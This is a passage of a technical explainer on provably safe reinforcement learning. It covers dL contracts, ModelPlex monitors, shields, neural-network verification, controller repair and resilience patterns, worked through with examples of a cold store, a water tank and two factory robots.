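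Agent 1 may rely on agent 2's promise while agent 2 relies on agent 1's. This circular reliance does not invalidate the proof, because the program checks all the promises together and the proof proceeds by induction over the time steps. An earlier method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) required the agents to be ordered so that each relied only on the promises of those before it.

The researchers prove three theorems. The first is that the team never violates its safety requirement if every agent chooses from its list. The second is that the certified contracts do not reduce performance if at least one of them permits the best safe behaviour. The third is that the team stays safe during training as long as contracts change only between episodes. A selection procedure makes these changes by trying different certified contracts and increasingly choosing those with which the team has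 recently earned the most reward. The researchers do not prove that this procedure finds the best contract.

They tested the method on six simulated tasks with two or three learning agents each:

| Task | What must always hold | Certified contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Two cars following a third keep their gaps within limits | 22 of 12,001 |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | An unloaded robot does not stay in the way of one carrying a requested shelf | 16 of 1,369 |
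| Flatland (trains on a single track) | No train ends up in a deadlock | 337 of 4,097 |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | No agent blocks a route reserved for another | 81 of 4,097 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to load food that is too heavy for those present | 390 of 4,097 |
| Pressure Plate | A runner can always get back through the doors until it reaches the goal | 1 of 2 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to the goal. If the runner has to assume the others could step off at any time, it may not enter a doorway at all. The certified contract requires the other two to stay on their plates until the runner arrives.

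In the warehouse, grid-route and pressure-plate tasks, no shield can enforce the chosen requirement if it must allow for any behaviour by teammates. Such shields exist for the other three tasks, but teams earned more reward with contracts. With contracts, the reward also approached that of a centrally controlled team. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the search for contracts beforehand.

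These results come from three runs per setting, in worlds with finitely many states and discrete time steps. The method does not cover what happens between two steps, which is the main concern of the distance contract. The warehouse requirement only concerns who gives way, not physical danger, because the simulator resolves collisions itself.

The idea of mutual promises carries over to the two robots on the factory floor, though. Suppose they decide at the same moments, measure the same distance s, and each promises to stay below a speed of (s − D)/(2·T_S). Together they then cover less than s − D before the next decision, so they always remain more than D apart. At 1.3 metres, each may drive at up to 0.5 m/s instead of waiting forever. The guarantee is also stronger than before, because it no longer needs the words "or stands still": neither robot can run into the other, moving or not.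 (Perfect brakes are still necessary.)

Some contracts between agents concern task success instead of safety. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) split a team task into subtasks and give each a time limit and a required probability of success. Any agent that meets these requirements can take over the subtask. In three benchmarks with five training runs each, the teams completed the task in every final evaluation, and comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. Such contracts help to answer whether the robots ever reach their goals, which passive safety leaves open, but they do not keep the robots apart. In the paper's running example, a maze with chess pieces as agents, several agents may occupy the same square.

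The two robots lose their guarantee as soon as one of them exceeds its agreed speed, whereas the original worst-case contract fails only if the opponent exceeds its physical maximum speed. People and machines from other manufacturers are not bound by any such agreement. A factory could therefore use mutual contracts among its own robots and the worst-case contract for all other opponents.

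## Enforcing the contract while the system runs

The theorems about the cold store, the water tank and the robot cover only agents that keep their contracts, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that an agent will. Engineers can check each action before it takes effect. If the agent has finished learning, they can also try to prove in advance that it never chooses a forbidden action. Either way, the physical system may still behave differently from the model.

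### From a proved model to a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that derives the contract's runtime check from the proved model by logical steps. The method, also called ModelPlex, is now part of the KeYmaera X tools. Since a contract is a formula, a programmer could also write the check by hand, but for a controller with many branches and variables, handwritten code might accept an action that the proved model excludes.

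ModelPlex treats a decision as a step from an old state to a new one and asks whether the controller in the model could have made that step. For the cold store, let a⁺, c⁺ and y⁺ be the cooling rate, clock and stored temperature after the decision. The question is then a formula with the diamond modality:

```
⟨ a := *;
  ?(0 ≤ a ∧ a ≤ A ∧ y + (W − a)·T_S ≤ L);
  c := 0 ⟩ ( a = a⁺ ∧ c = c⁺ ∧ y = y⁺ )
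```

The axioms of dL turn the arbitrary assignment into "there is a value of a", the test into "and", and the assignment to c into a substitution. The only value of a that can work is a⁺, so the quantifier disappears too:

```
0 ≤ a⁺ ∧ a⁺ ≤ A ∧ y + (W − a⁺)·T_S ≤ L  ∧  c⁺ = 0 ∧ y⁺ = y
```

The first three conditions are the contract. The last two require the software to reset the clock and keep the stored temperature unchanged. A program can evaluate this formula with a few additions, multiplications and comparisons. An action passes only if the model's controller could have chosen it, so the safety theorem covers every action that passes.

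The monitor is itself a program, so it can contain rounding or compiler errors. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs from the dL model to an executable program. They used three theorem provers, one to verify KeYmaera X itself, and tested the resulting controllers and monitors on commercially available robot hardware. Without such a chain, engineers should at least add a small margin for rounding.

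### Where the replacement action comes from

If an action fails the check, the system needs another one immediately, because the plant keeps running. It can use the action that the contract always permits, such as turning the cold store's cooling to full or stopping the robot.

Whenever a check fails, a computer could in principle find a permitted action by solving an arithmetic problem. To save time, tools such as ModelPlex instead require the user to specify a fallback action in advance. Feng and colleagues say this is never a problem in practice, because anyone who proves that a permitted action exists has to describe one anyway.

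The fallback satisfies the contract, so it leads to another state in which the invariant holds and a permitted action exists. This argument requires the system to start in such a state. If someone switches on the monitor when the cold store is at 10 degrees, even full cooling fails the check, because the store could still be at 8.5 degrees five minutes later.

The choice of fallback also affects performance. Suppose the agent proposes no cooling at 7.5 degrees, where the contract requires a rate of at least 0.1 degrees per minute. Replacing the proposal with exactly 0.1 is as safe as full cooling at 0.5 and changes the agent's plan much less. Full cooling is easier to implement, though, because the program doesn't have to solve the contract for a.

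### Shielding the agent while it learns

A monitor with a fallback can also protect the system during training, when the agent tries actions with effects that are still unknown. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, introduced this for monitors derived from dL proofs and proved that their method preserves the safety guarantee during learning. In a simple model of adaptive cruise control, the agent also kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, presented shields that correct an action only if it would violate a requirement written in temporal logic.

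In the cold store, a single shielded decision could go as follows:

1. The agent receives a reading of 7.5 degrees and proposes to switch the cooling off.
2. The monitor calculates the worst case, 7.5 + 0.2·5 = 8.5 degrees. This is above 8, so the proposal fails.
3. The shield replaces the proposal with full cooling.
4. The cooling unit runs for 5 minutes. If heat enters at 0.1 degrees per minute, the temperature falls to 5.5 degrees.
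5. The agent receives the new reading and a low reward, because full cooling uses a lot of electricity.
6. The learning algorithm stores this experience and later uses it to improve the policy.

In the last step, the programmer has to decide which action to record. Feng and colleagues record the proposed action. For the cold store, the record would then show that switching the cooling off at 7.5 degrees leads to 5.5 degrees and a high electricity bill. This is true of the cold store with its shield, which they treat as a single environment, but not of the cold store alone. The agent can learn to avoid proposals whose replacements earn a low reward, but it has no incentive to avoid an unsafe proposal if the replacement earns a good reward. Operators therefore can't assume that the agent will be safe if they remove the shield after training.

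Recording the executed action instead would give the algorithm correct data about the store. But the data would not show what happens when the agent proposes to switch the cooling off, so the agent might keep proposing it.

Several researchers have suggested subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the monitor rejects a proposed action. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) tried this in the Atari game *Road Runner*. The penalty lowered overall performance and did not steer the agent away from unsafe states. This result comes from a single game, so penalties may work better elsewhere.

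Because the agent learned from screen images, it could learn to collect bird seed, which earns reward but is irrelevant to safety. The monitor needed only the positions of a car and a coyote, which the program found by comparing the image with stored templates. The guarantee depends on recognising these dangerous objects correctly, and the researchers left the reliability of that recognition to future work.

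A shield also limits what the agent can learn. The agent in the cold store never learns that it could leave the cooling off at 7.5 degrees on a quiet night. If the contract is much stricter than necessary, more training doesn't help, because the shield stops the agent from trying better actions.

### Proving a network safe before it runs

Once training is over, the policy is a fixed function, often a neural network, and engineers can examine it before anyone uses it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn the ModelPlex monitor into a specification for the network. They look for a state that satisfies

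```
invariant  ∧  ¬monitor
```

with the network's own output as the proposed action. If no such state exists, the network makes only decisions that the proved controller could also make. The safety theorem then holds with the network in the controller's place, for runs of any length. States outside the invariant don't matter because the system never reaches them.

Efficient tools for analysing networks accept only linear constraints. The cold store's contract is linear once the constants have numerical values, but a contract that involves braking distance is not, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed the Mosaic algorithm, which encloses each curved boundary between straight pieces, divides the inputs into regions and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing tool.

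This approximation can produce false alarms, which Mosaic rules out with an exact arithmetic solver. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is linear within each small region, so the solver can check whether a suspected violation there is real. In the aircraft study described below, this check was necessary to prove one of the networks safe.

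Teuber and colleagues applied the method to three systems:

| System | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of them led to crashes | 47 to 300 seconds per analysis |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, with the other aircraft in level flight | Safe after two of the eight possible previous instructions to the pilot, unsafe after the other six | About 20 minutes for each safe case, 3.7 to 5.5 hours for each unsafe one |
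| Steering a Zeppelin in gusty wind | Potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space | 4.1 hours |

In one of the unsafe aircraft cases, the network issued an instruction to climb and then one to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two safe results do not extend to an intruder that is climbing or descending, for which the researchers found counterexamples even after the same two previous instructions.

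The Zeppelin controller had completed 30,000 time steps of testing without a crash. Its training and testing used uniformly random gusts, which almost never produced the dangerous sequences. A proof or a search for counterexamples doesn't depend on how likely such sequences are.

The method can also guide retraining. For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues started about 13 per cent of the new training runs in the regions where they had found counterexamples. After two rounds, the network was safe except at very small distances, where an emergency brake can take over.

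If the proof succeeds, the system no longer needs to check the agent's actions during operation, which saves computing time and avoids sudden interventions. After retraining, the dL proof and the specification remain valid, but the engineers have to analyse the new network. This analysis took a few minutes for cruise control and could take hours for a network like those in the aircraft study. An agent that keeps learning during operation would need a new analysis after every update, so a shield suits it better.

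Network size is another limit. The largest networks in the study had 270 ReLU units, which is enough for some control tasks but very small by modern machine learning standards. A runtime monitor works with a network of any size because it checks only the proposed action.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining changes the whole policy and may introduce new mistakes. Blocking the last action before an accident may not help, because a car may already be going too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that looks for the earlier decision that has to change.

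The controllers that ReachECO repairs divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action for each. ReachECO starts with a reachability analysis. If the calculated set of states touches an unsafe region, the program searches for alternative actions after which the system can continue safely. If it finds none, it goes back one step and tries again. A solver then looks for a single choice of actions that satisfies all the requirements the program has found. The program adds the changes to the controller as a patch, leaving its behaviour in all other cells the same.

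Kresse and colleagues prove that a repaired controller is safe for the analysed period. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the guarantee has no time limit. The method can end without a result, for example when its estimate of the reachable states is too coarse.

In the cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. When the program was given in advance the states from which a crash was unavoidable, repair and verification took about 2 seconds. Repeatedly retraining ReLU networks and checking them with Teuber and colleagues' tool took about 1,760 seconds on average and changed the controllers' behaviour much more. The two methods used different kinds of controllers, so the times are not directly comparable.

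ReachECO doesn't use dL, but a dL proof could make it faster. In cruise control, the loop invariant describes the states in which braking can still prevent a crash. With this information, the program only had to look one step ahead. For distances up to 30, repair then took 3 seconds, compared with 163 seconds when the program neither had this information nor gathered it during the search.

In another task, the original controller drove a simulated car 1,000 times without an unsafe event but failed verification. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The original may have had a rare fault, or the reachability estimate may have been too pessimistic. All three test systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

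### When the plant does not match the model

Suppose the agent keeps its contract, but someone leaves the cold store's door open on a hot day and heat enters faster than W. The monitor derived above still accepts the agent's actions because it calculates with W and never checks whether W is right. A network that passed the offline proof has the same problem.

Detecting the open door requires a different monitor. In *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer distinguishes controller monitors, which check the agent's decisions, from model monitors, which check whether the observed behaviour fits the model. For the cold store, let y be the last reading, a the cooling rate since then, and y⁺ a new reading t minutes later. The model allows any heat inflow from 0 to W, so its monitor is

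```
t ≤ T_S  ∧  y − a·t ≤ y⁺  ∧  y⁺ ≤ y + (W − a)·t
```

In the model, the temperature rises by at most 1 degree in 5 minutes when the cooling is off. A rise from 6.5 to 7.8 degrees in that time therefore sets off an alarm before the vaccines are too warm. A rise from 7 to 8.3 degrees also sets off the alarm, but the vaccines are already too warm. A model monitor can't prevent the first harmful deviation, because it detects a deviation only after it has happened.

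If both monitors have accepted every step, the model can reach all the recorded states, so they are safe. This holds only if the sensors are correct, and it guarantees little about the time between readings. If the door is open for only two minutes, the temperature may rise above 8 degrees and return to a plausible value before the next reading.

Once the model monitor has failed, the theorem guarantees nothing about what happens next. Full cooling is still a sensible response. It will work if heat enters at 0.4 degrees per minute, since the unit can remove 0.5, but not if the unit has broken down. Engineers can include expected disturbances in the model from the beginning, as the next section explains, but the model will always leave out others.

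Fulton and Platzer let the agent stop pursuing efficiency after a violation and learn how to return to states that the model describes. No proof covers its actions until it returns. Fulton and colleagues report that using the gap between prediction and observation as the learning objective seems to work when errors are small and occasional, but they don't consider it very principled. They would prefer the system to determine why its prediction failed, correct its model and derive new control rules with a new proof. In their exploratory experiments, an agent that learned the effects of its own actions found much better safety limits than those its designers had supplied.

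### Loosening the limits as knowledge grows

A model can also be too pessimistic. Feng and colleagues deal with this by relaxing the shield's limits as measurements come in.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. If the driver or agent commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θ·u + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield works with a lower bound θ_lo for θ and an upper bound φ_hi for φ. If B is the strongest braking command, the train brakes at a rate of at least

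```
θ_lo·B − φ_hi
```

The proof treats both bounds as symbols, so it remains valid when their values change. Better bounds show that the train can brake harder than assumed, so the shield lets it accelerate for longer. Feng and colleagues require that better bounds can only enlarge the set of safe states. Otherwise, an update could leave the train in a state from which the shield can't guarantee safety.

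The bounds come from noisy measurements. Suppose heat enters the cold store at a constant but unknown rate, and each measurement of this rate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 0.02 degrees per minute. With n measurements, the following bound is too low with a probability of at most ε:

```
average + z·σ/√n
```

For ε = 0.000001, z is about 4.75. If a single measurement gives 0.05, the bound is 0.145 degrees per minute, and the agent may leave the cooling off up to about 7.3 degrees. With 25 measurements and the same average, the bound is 0.069, and the agent may leave it off up to about 7.65 degrees. With the original worst case of 0.2, the limit was 7 degrees.

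Each new estimate uses up part of a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designers accept. The agent can learn when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it isn't allowed to see the measured values when it makes these choices. If it could, it might keep only the measurements that happened to be favourable. For the same reason, the shield doesn't reuse a measurement in a later decision. When the budget runs out, the bounds stay as they are, and the agent can continue indefinitely.

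Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the total budget. When an agent trains in separate episodes, the budgets add up. With their budget of 0.0000001 per episode, 4,000 episodes have a combined failure probability of at most 0.0004.

The evaluation of the method covers four case studies, one in two versions. The table gives averages over three training runs. The fixed shield uses only the initial cautious limits. No crashes occurred with either shield.

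| Task | Reward without shield | Crashes in training without shield | Reward with fixed shield | Reward with adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisier sensors | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
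| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The fixed shield greatly reduces reward, and the adaptive shield recovers at least half of the loss in every task. With the fixed shield, the robot could not learn to cross the river. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. In the aircraft task, the agent treats the intruder as hostile until it has enough evidence that the intruder follows the collision avoidance rules.

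The simulations had no crashes, as the theorem predicts, because the simulated worlds satisfied its assumptions. In a real system, the physics must belong to the family of models the expert wrote down, and the measurement noise must follow the stated distribution. If the train's braking force depends on the weather but is constant in the model, the estimated bounds may be wrong with a probability much higher than ε.

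The adaptive shield lengthened training by 2 to 14 per cent. Most of the extra time went into estimating the bounds, and the rest, including checking and replacing actions, took less than a quarter of a millisecond per step. The case studies required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help. According to Feng and colleagues, an experienced KeYmaera X user can complete each of the other five in less than an hour.

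### The approaches compared

Engineers can combine these approaches, for example by using an offline proof for the network and a model monitor for the plant. All of the approaches depend on accurate sensors.

| Approach | What it checks | When | Cost | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor with fallback | Each proposed action | Before the action takes effect | Very little computing time, but interventions can reduce performance | The physical model and the monitor's code |
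| Shield during training | Each action the agent tries | From the first training step | Less exploration and often less reward | The same, and the shield has to stay in place afterwards |
| Offline proof (Teuber and colleagues) | The network's output in every state that satisfies the invariant | After each round of training | Minutes to hours, for networks of up to 270 units so far | The physical model and the network analysis tool |
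| Controller repair (Kresse and colleagues) | All states the system might reach over many steps | After a failed verification | Seconds to minutes in the cruise-control and car tests, but only for systems with few variables | The physical model and the reachability calculation |
| Model monitor | Whether observed changes fit the model | At each new reading | A few comparisons, but the alarm can come too late | That nothing harmful happens between readings |
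| Adaptive shield (Feng and colleagues) | Each action, against limits that improve with data | Before the action takes effect | 2 to 14 per cent more training time and a small permitted probability of failure | The family of models and the assumed measurement noise |

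## Keeping guarantees under failures, noise and delays

The proofs for the tank and the robot assume that pumps deliver what the agent requests, sensors are exact and the agent decides on time. A single pump failure can break the tank's safety guarantee. In the earlier example, the tank held 3.0 metres of water, the minimum was 2.0 metres and the agent decided hourly. It could offer consumers 1.5 metres per hour if it requested an inflow of at least 0.5 metres per hour. If it requests exactly 0.5 and the pump fails right after the decision, consumers can draw the tank down to 1.5 metres within the hour, even though the agent has kept its contract.

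A failed pump gives no inflow, so a contract that allows for failures has to require

```
3.0 + (0 − sup)·1 ≥ 2.0
```

The supply limit can then be at most 1.0 metre per hour, or 40 m³/h for the tank's 40 m² base. This keeps the tank safe, but the agent may supply the whole reserve in the first hour of an outage and leave consumers with nothing in the second. Adelt, Mensing and Herber (2024), in *Reusable Specification Patterns for Verification of Resilience in Autonomous Hybrid Systems*, therefore also prove how much service a system still provides during a disturbance, and when it returns to normal.

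### Resilience as a set of service levels

They start from the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie's informal definition of resilience as "the persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes". In *Resilience*, Laprie (2007) built this on the older notion of dependability, the ability to deliver such service, and remarked that computing researchers had mostly used "resilient" as another word for fault-tolerant. As the slides of the *Second Open Workshop* of ReSIST, a European research network on resilient computing, note, a resilient system may fail under this definition, as long as it does not do so unacceptably often or severely.

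A proof needs exact definitions of "service" and "changes". Adelt and colleagues model the changes as stressors, which are disturbances added to the hybrid program. They describe the service by a few service levels. Each level consists of a range of permitted actions and the safety limits that hold while the level is active, with one limit for low stress and usually a weaker one for high stress.

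| Service level | What the agent may do | Guaranteed under low stress | Guaranteed under high stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, full service | Choose any inflow, with the supply limit at its maximum sup_max | h ≥ h_full | h ≥ h_dgr |
| Tank, degraded service | Choose any inflow, with a smaller supply limit sup_dgr | h ≥ h_dgr | h ≥ h_min |
| Tank, no service | Choose any inflow, with the supply closed | h ≥ h_min | h ≥ h_min |
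| Robot, moving | Choose any speed from v_min to v_max | Distance greater than θ_evd | Distance greater than θ_stp |
| Robot, stopped | Stand still | No distance | No distance |

The water levels satisfy h_min < h_dgr < h_full. The robot's evasion distance θ_evd leaves an opponent enough room to get out of the way. At the shorter stopping distance θ_stp, the robot can still stop before a possible collision.

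For the tank, the agent could previously pick any supply limit, but now it has only three to choose from. It can still choose the inflow, which is where it can save energy.

### Adding disturbances to the program

There are four stressor patterns. In the table, i_rl is the inflow the agent requests and i is the inflow that arrives. Dots stand for parts that stay the same.

| Pattern and example | Original program | Program with the stressor |
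|---|---|---|
| Discrete noise: inaccurate distance sensor | `s := ‖p_r − p_a‖` | `η := *; ?(η ≤ η_high); s := ‖p_r − p_a‖ + η` |
| Continuous noise: leaking tank | `{h' = i − d, ...}` | `l := *; ?(0 ≤ l ∧ l ≤ l_high); {h' = i − d − l, ...}` |
| Failure: broken pump | `i := min(i_max, i_rl)` | `i := min(i_max, i_rl) ∪ i := 0` |
| Delay: late agent | `if (c ≥ T_S) {...}; {... & c ≤ T_S}` | `e := *; ?(0 ≤ e ∧ e ≤ e_high); if (c ≥ T_S + e) {...}; {... & c ≤ T_S + e}` |

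Discrete noise changes a value when the software computes it. The sensor's error η has an upper bound but no lower one. The proof doesn't need a lower bound because an opponent that seems too close only makes the robot more cautious.

Continuous noise changes the differential equation, so it acts for as long as the system evolves. For the robot, this noise is drift, which multiplies the commanded velocity by a factor δ between −δ_high and δ_high. This covers a robot that moves faster or slower than commanded, or backwards, but not one that slides down a ramp when commanded to stand still, because multiplying a commanded velocity of zero by δ still gives zero.

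The failure pattern adds a second branch. The choice between branches recurs in every pass of the loop, so the pump can fail and recover at any time and any number of times.

The delay pattern lets the clock run past the sample time T_S by up to e_high. The condition `c ≥ T_S + e` in the program and the matching bound in the evolution domain have to change together. If only the program condition changed, physical time would stop at T_S, and the model would omit what happens while the agent is late.

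In all four patterns, the disturbed program keeps every run of the original. For additive noise, this means that the range must include 0, and for a factor such as drift, it must include 1. With S(α) for the program α plus its stressor, the argument is the same one that allowed a contract to stand in for the agent:

```
⟦α⟧ ⊆ ⟦S(α)⟧,   so   [S(α)]P → [α]P
```

A single proof therefore covers both disturbed and undisturbed operation. If a modeller instead gave the sensor an error between 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the model would contain no run with an accurate sensor, and the proof would not cover the most ordinary case. However, an old proof for α does not cover S(α), and an agent that keeps only its old contract may be unsafe under stress, as the broken pump showed.

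Stressors cover the changes that somebody has thought of. ReSIST distinguishes foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseen changes, from the short to the long term. No pattern in the table would capture new types of threats, which Laprie gives as an example of unforeseen changes.

### The resilience contract

The contract for the agent joins two threshold patterns. With v for the safety-critical variable and A for the actions permitted at a service level, it reads

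```
a ∈ A  ∧  v + wcr_low(s, a, T_S) ≥ θ_low
       ∧  v + wcr_high(s, a, T_S) ≥ θ_high
```

The two worst-case reactions differ in how much stress they assume. For pump failures, low stress means that the pump works, so the level changes by (i_rl − sup)·T_S in the worst case. Under high stress nothing flows in, and the change is −sup·T_S. (In the proceedings volume, *Formal Methods* (Platzer, Rozier and colleagues, 2025), the contracts subtract the worst-case reactions. The listed reactions already carry their signs, however, so the correct reading is to add them.)

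Both conditions apply at every decision, whether or not anything is wrong. The agent has to act so that a failure in the next minute would do only limited harm, but it doesn't have to know that a pump has failed.

The program then selects the highest level for which a suitable action exists:

```
if (c ≥ T_S) {
  c := 0;  i_rl := *;  sup := *;
  if (some action satisfies Full)           { ?Full }
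  else if (some action satisfies Degraded)  { ?Degraded }
  else                                      { ?None } }
```

Under the original contract, the agent could keep the supply to consumers closed forever. The order of the tests in this program requires the agent to provide full service whenever that is feasible.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The agent decides hourly, and an adjustable pump delivers up to 2.0 metres per hour. Full service is 1.5 metres per hour (60 m³/h), and degraded service is 0.5 (20 m³/h). The minimum level is 2.0 metres. A sensible h_dgr is 2.5 metres, because this is enough for one hour of degraded service without any inflow. Likewise, h_full can be 4.0 metres, because one hour of full service without inflow then still leaves 2.5. The contract for full service becomes

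```
h + (i_rl − 1.5)·1 ≥ 4.0   ∧   h − 1.5·1 ≥ 2.5
```

so the agent needs at least 4.0 metres of water. If the tank had to stay at or above h_full even during a failure, the agent would need 5.5 metres. Accepting a lower limit under high stress makes full service available much more often.

Suppose the level is 4.2 metres and the pump breaks just after the agent has chosen full service. In the worst case, 2.7 metres remain after an hour. Full service is no longer feasible, but degraded service is, because it would leave 2.2 metres after another hour without inflow. After that, another hour of degraded service could lower the level to 1.7 metres, so the agent has to close the supply, and the tank stays at 2.2 metres.

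At 3.0 metres, the agent supplies 0.5 metres per hour, although 1.0 would be safe until the next decision. The smaller supply makes the reserve last two hours instead of one. A designer can add more levels to make the supply fall in smaller steps, but must then choose more thresholds and prove more cases. Adelt and colleagues leave studying this trade-off to future work.

The proof that the tank never falls below h_min is even shorter than the one without failures. All three contracts guarantee h − sup·T_S ≥ h_min, and the invariant is

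```
J:   c ≤ T_S  ∧  h − sup·(T_S − c) ≥ h_min
```

After t hours of flow, the forecast in J has changed by i·t + (sup − d)·t. Neither term can be negative, so the forecast is still at least h_min, and the water level is never below the forecast. The argument requires nothing of the pump except that the inflow is not negative, so it holds no matter when the pump fails or for how long.

### What stress costs the robot

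For the robot, the undisturbed contract with a required distance of 0.8 metres, a sample time of 0.5 seconds and an opponent moving at up to 1 m/s allowed speeds below 1.4 m/s at a distance of 2.0 metres. If the sensor can report up to 0.2 metres too much, the true distance may be only 1.8 metres, and the condition becomes

```
2.0 − 0.5·(‖v_r‖ + 1) − 0.2 > 0.8
```

so the robot has to stay below 1.0 m/s. At that speed, in the worst case, the two machines cover 1.0 metre before the next decision, which takes them from 1.8 metres apart to 0.8.

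A delayed decision lengthens the interval in the formula, and drift multiplies the robot's speed but not the opponent's.

| Disturbance | Condition at a measured distance of 2.0 m | Speed must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 − 0.5·(v + 1) > 0.8 | 1.4 m/s |
| Sensor reads up to 0.2 m too far | 2.0 − 0.5·(v + 1) − 0.2 > 0.8 | 1.0 m/s |
| Decision up to 0.2 s late | 2.0 − 0.7·(v + 1) > 0.8 | 0.7 m/s |
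| Robot up to 20 per cent too fast | 2.0 − 0.5·(1.2·v + 1) > 0.8 | 1.2 m/s |
| All three together | 2.0 − 0.7·(1.2·v + 1) − 0.2 > 0.8 | 0.4 m/s |

The weaker limit for high stress helps here too. Suppose the sensor is normally accurate to 0.2 metres but can occasionally be 0.7 metres off. A contract that demanded 0.8 metres of true distance in both cases would stop the robot at a reading of 2.0 metres. If the engineer accepts a stopping distance of 0.4 metres for the rare large error, the second condition is

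```
2.0 − 0.5·(‖v_r‖ + 1) − 0.7 > 0.4
```

and the robot may drive at almost 0.8 m/s. It has to respect this limit even when the sensor happens to be accurate, because it cannot tell.

### Recording stress with observers

A guarantee such as "if the pump has been out for less than two hours, consumers still get water" refers to the past, but the postcondition of a box formula can only use the final values of variables in a run. The program therefore has to record when the pump failed.

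Adelt and colleagues use observers for this. The observer for the pump looks like this, with t for the total time elapsed:

```
f_old := f;
( (f := 0; i := min(i_max, i_rl))  ∪  (f := 1; i := 0) );
if (f > f_old) { t_fail := t;  h_fail := h;  sup_fail := sup };
if (f < f_old) { t_repair := t }
```

The variable f is 1 while the pump is out of service. When f changes from 0 to 1, the program stores the current time, water level and supply limit. When f changes back, the program stores the time of repair. The robot's observers do the same whenever a delay, sensor error or drift crosses the boundary between low and high stress.

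An observer must not change the system's behaviour. The code above meets this requirement because it writes only to its own variables, which the pump, the agent and the water never read. An observer with a test could delete runs, possibly including the dangerous ones.

With the stored values, the promise to consumers becomes a formula:

```
i = 0  ∧  t − t_fail ≤ t_max  ∧  sup_fail ≥ sup_max  ∧  h_fail > h_full
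   →   sup ≥ sup_dgr  ∧  h ≥ h_min
```

In the example, t_max can be any value below two hours. A failure at just over 4.0 metres leaves more than 2.5 metres after an hour of full service and more than 2.0 metres after a further hour of degraded service.

Observers are used only in the proof, so the real plant doesn't need them. The robot's observer can therefore record the exact sensor error, which no real robot could measure.

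### The ten verified properties

Adelt and colleagues proved the following ten properties in KeYmaera X.

| System and stressor | What always holds |
|---|---|
| Tank, pump failures | If the pump failed during full service and has been out for less than a set time, consumers still get at least degraded service |
| | Once the pump has worked for a certain time after a repair, consumers get at least degraded service |
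| | Once it has worked for a (longer) set time, they get full service |
| | The water level never falls below the minimum |
| Robot, late decisions | If no long delay has ever occurred, the robot keeps the evasion distance or stands still |
| | If a long delay has occurred, it keeps at least the stopping distance or stands still |
| | If the delay has become short again while the opponent was beyond the evasion distance, the robot again keeps the evasion distance or stands still |
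| Robot, sensor noise | If no large error has ever occurred, it keeps the evasion distance or stands still |
| | If a large error has occurred, it keeps at least the stopping distance or stands still |
| Robot, drift | If severe drift has occurred, it keeps at least the stopping distance or stands still |

The University of Münster lists earlier proofs by the group that the robot avoids collisions when a sensor is disturbed (2021) and that both systems are resilient (2022). According to the 2024 paper, this work had only a rudimentary notion of service levels and no reusable patterns for stressors and observers.

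Some of the formulas are weaker than the sentences in the table that describe them. The two properties about a repaired pump apply only at moments when the inflow equals i_max. They do not apply while an agent runs the pump at half power to save energy, however long the pump has been working.

For noise and drift, the observers record when the stress becomes high but not when it becomes low again. After a single large sensor error, the theorem therefore guarantees only the stopping distance for the rest of the run. The property about a delay that has become short again shows how to fix this, and the same construction should work for noise.

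Each property also comes from a model with only one kind of stressor. In the speed table, a robot with an inaccurate sensor, late decisions and drift has to drive much more slowly than a robot with any one of these problems, so the separate theorems do not imply a theorem about all three together. For the tank, the paper gives worst-case reactions for leaks and late decisions, but its ten properties cover only pump failures. A leak would need the extra assumption that the pump can replace the water that leaks out, because closing the supply does not stop the leak.

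### Returning to a higher level

The if-else program selects the best feasible level but cannot make a better level feasible. In the example, the tank stood at 2.2 metres with the supply closed. If the pump works again, an agent may still request no inflow to save electricity. The water level would stay above the minimum without inflow, so consumers could wait forever for the supply to reopen.

The recovery pattern excludes this. Under low stress, the safety-critical variable has to rise by at least a recovery rate rr:

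```
v + wcr_low(s, a, T_S)  ≥  v + rr·T_S
```

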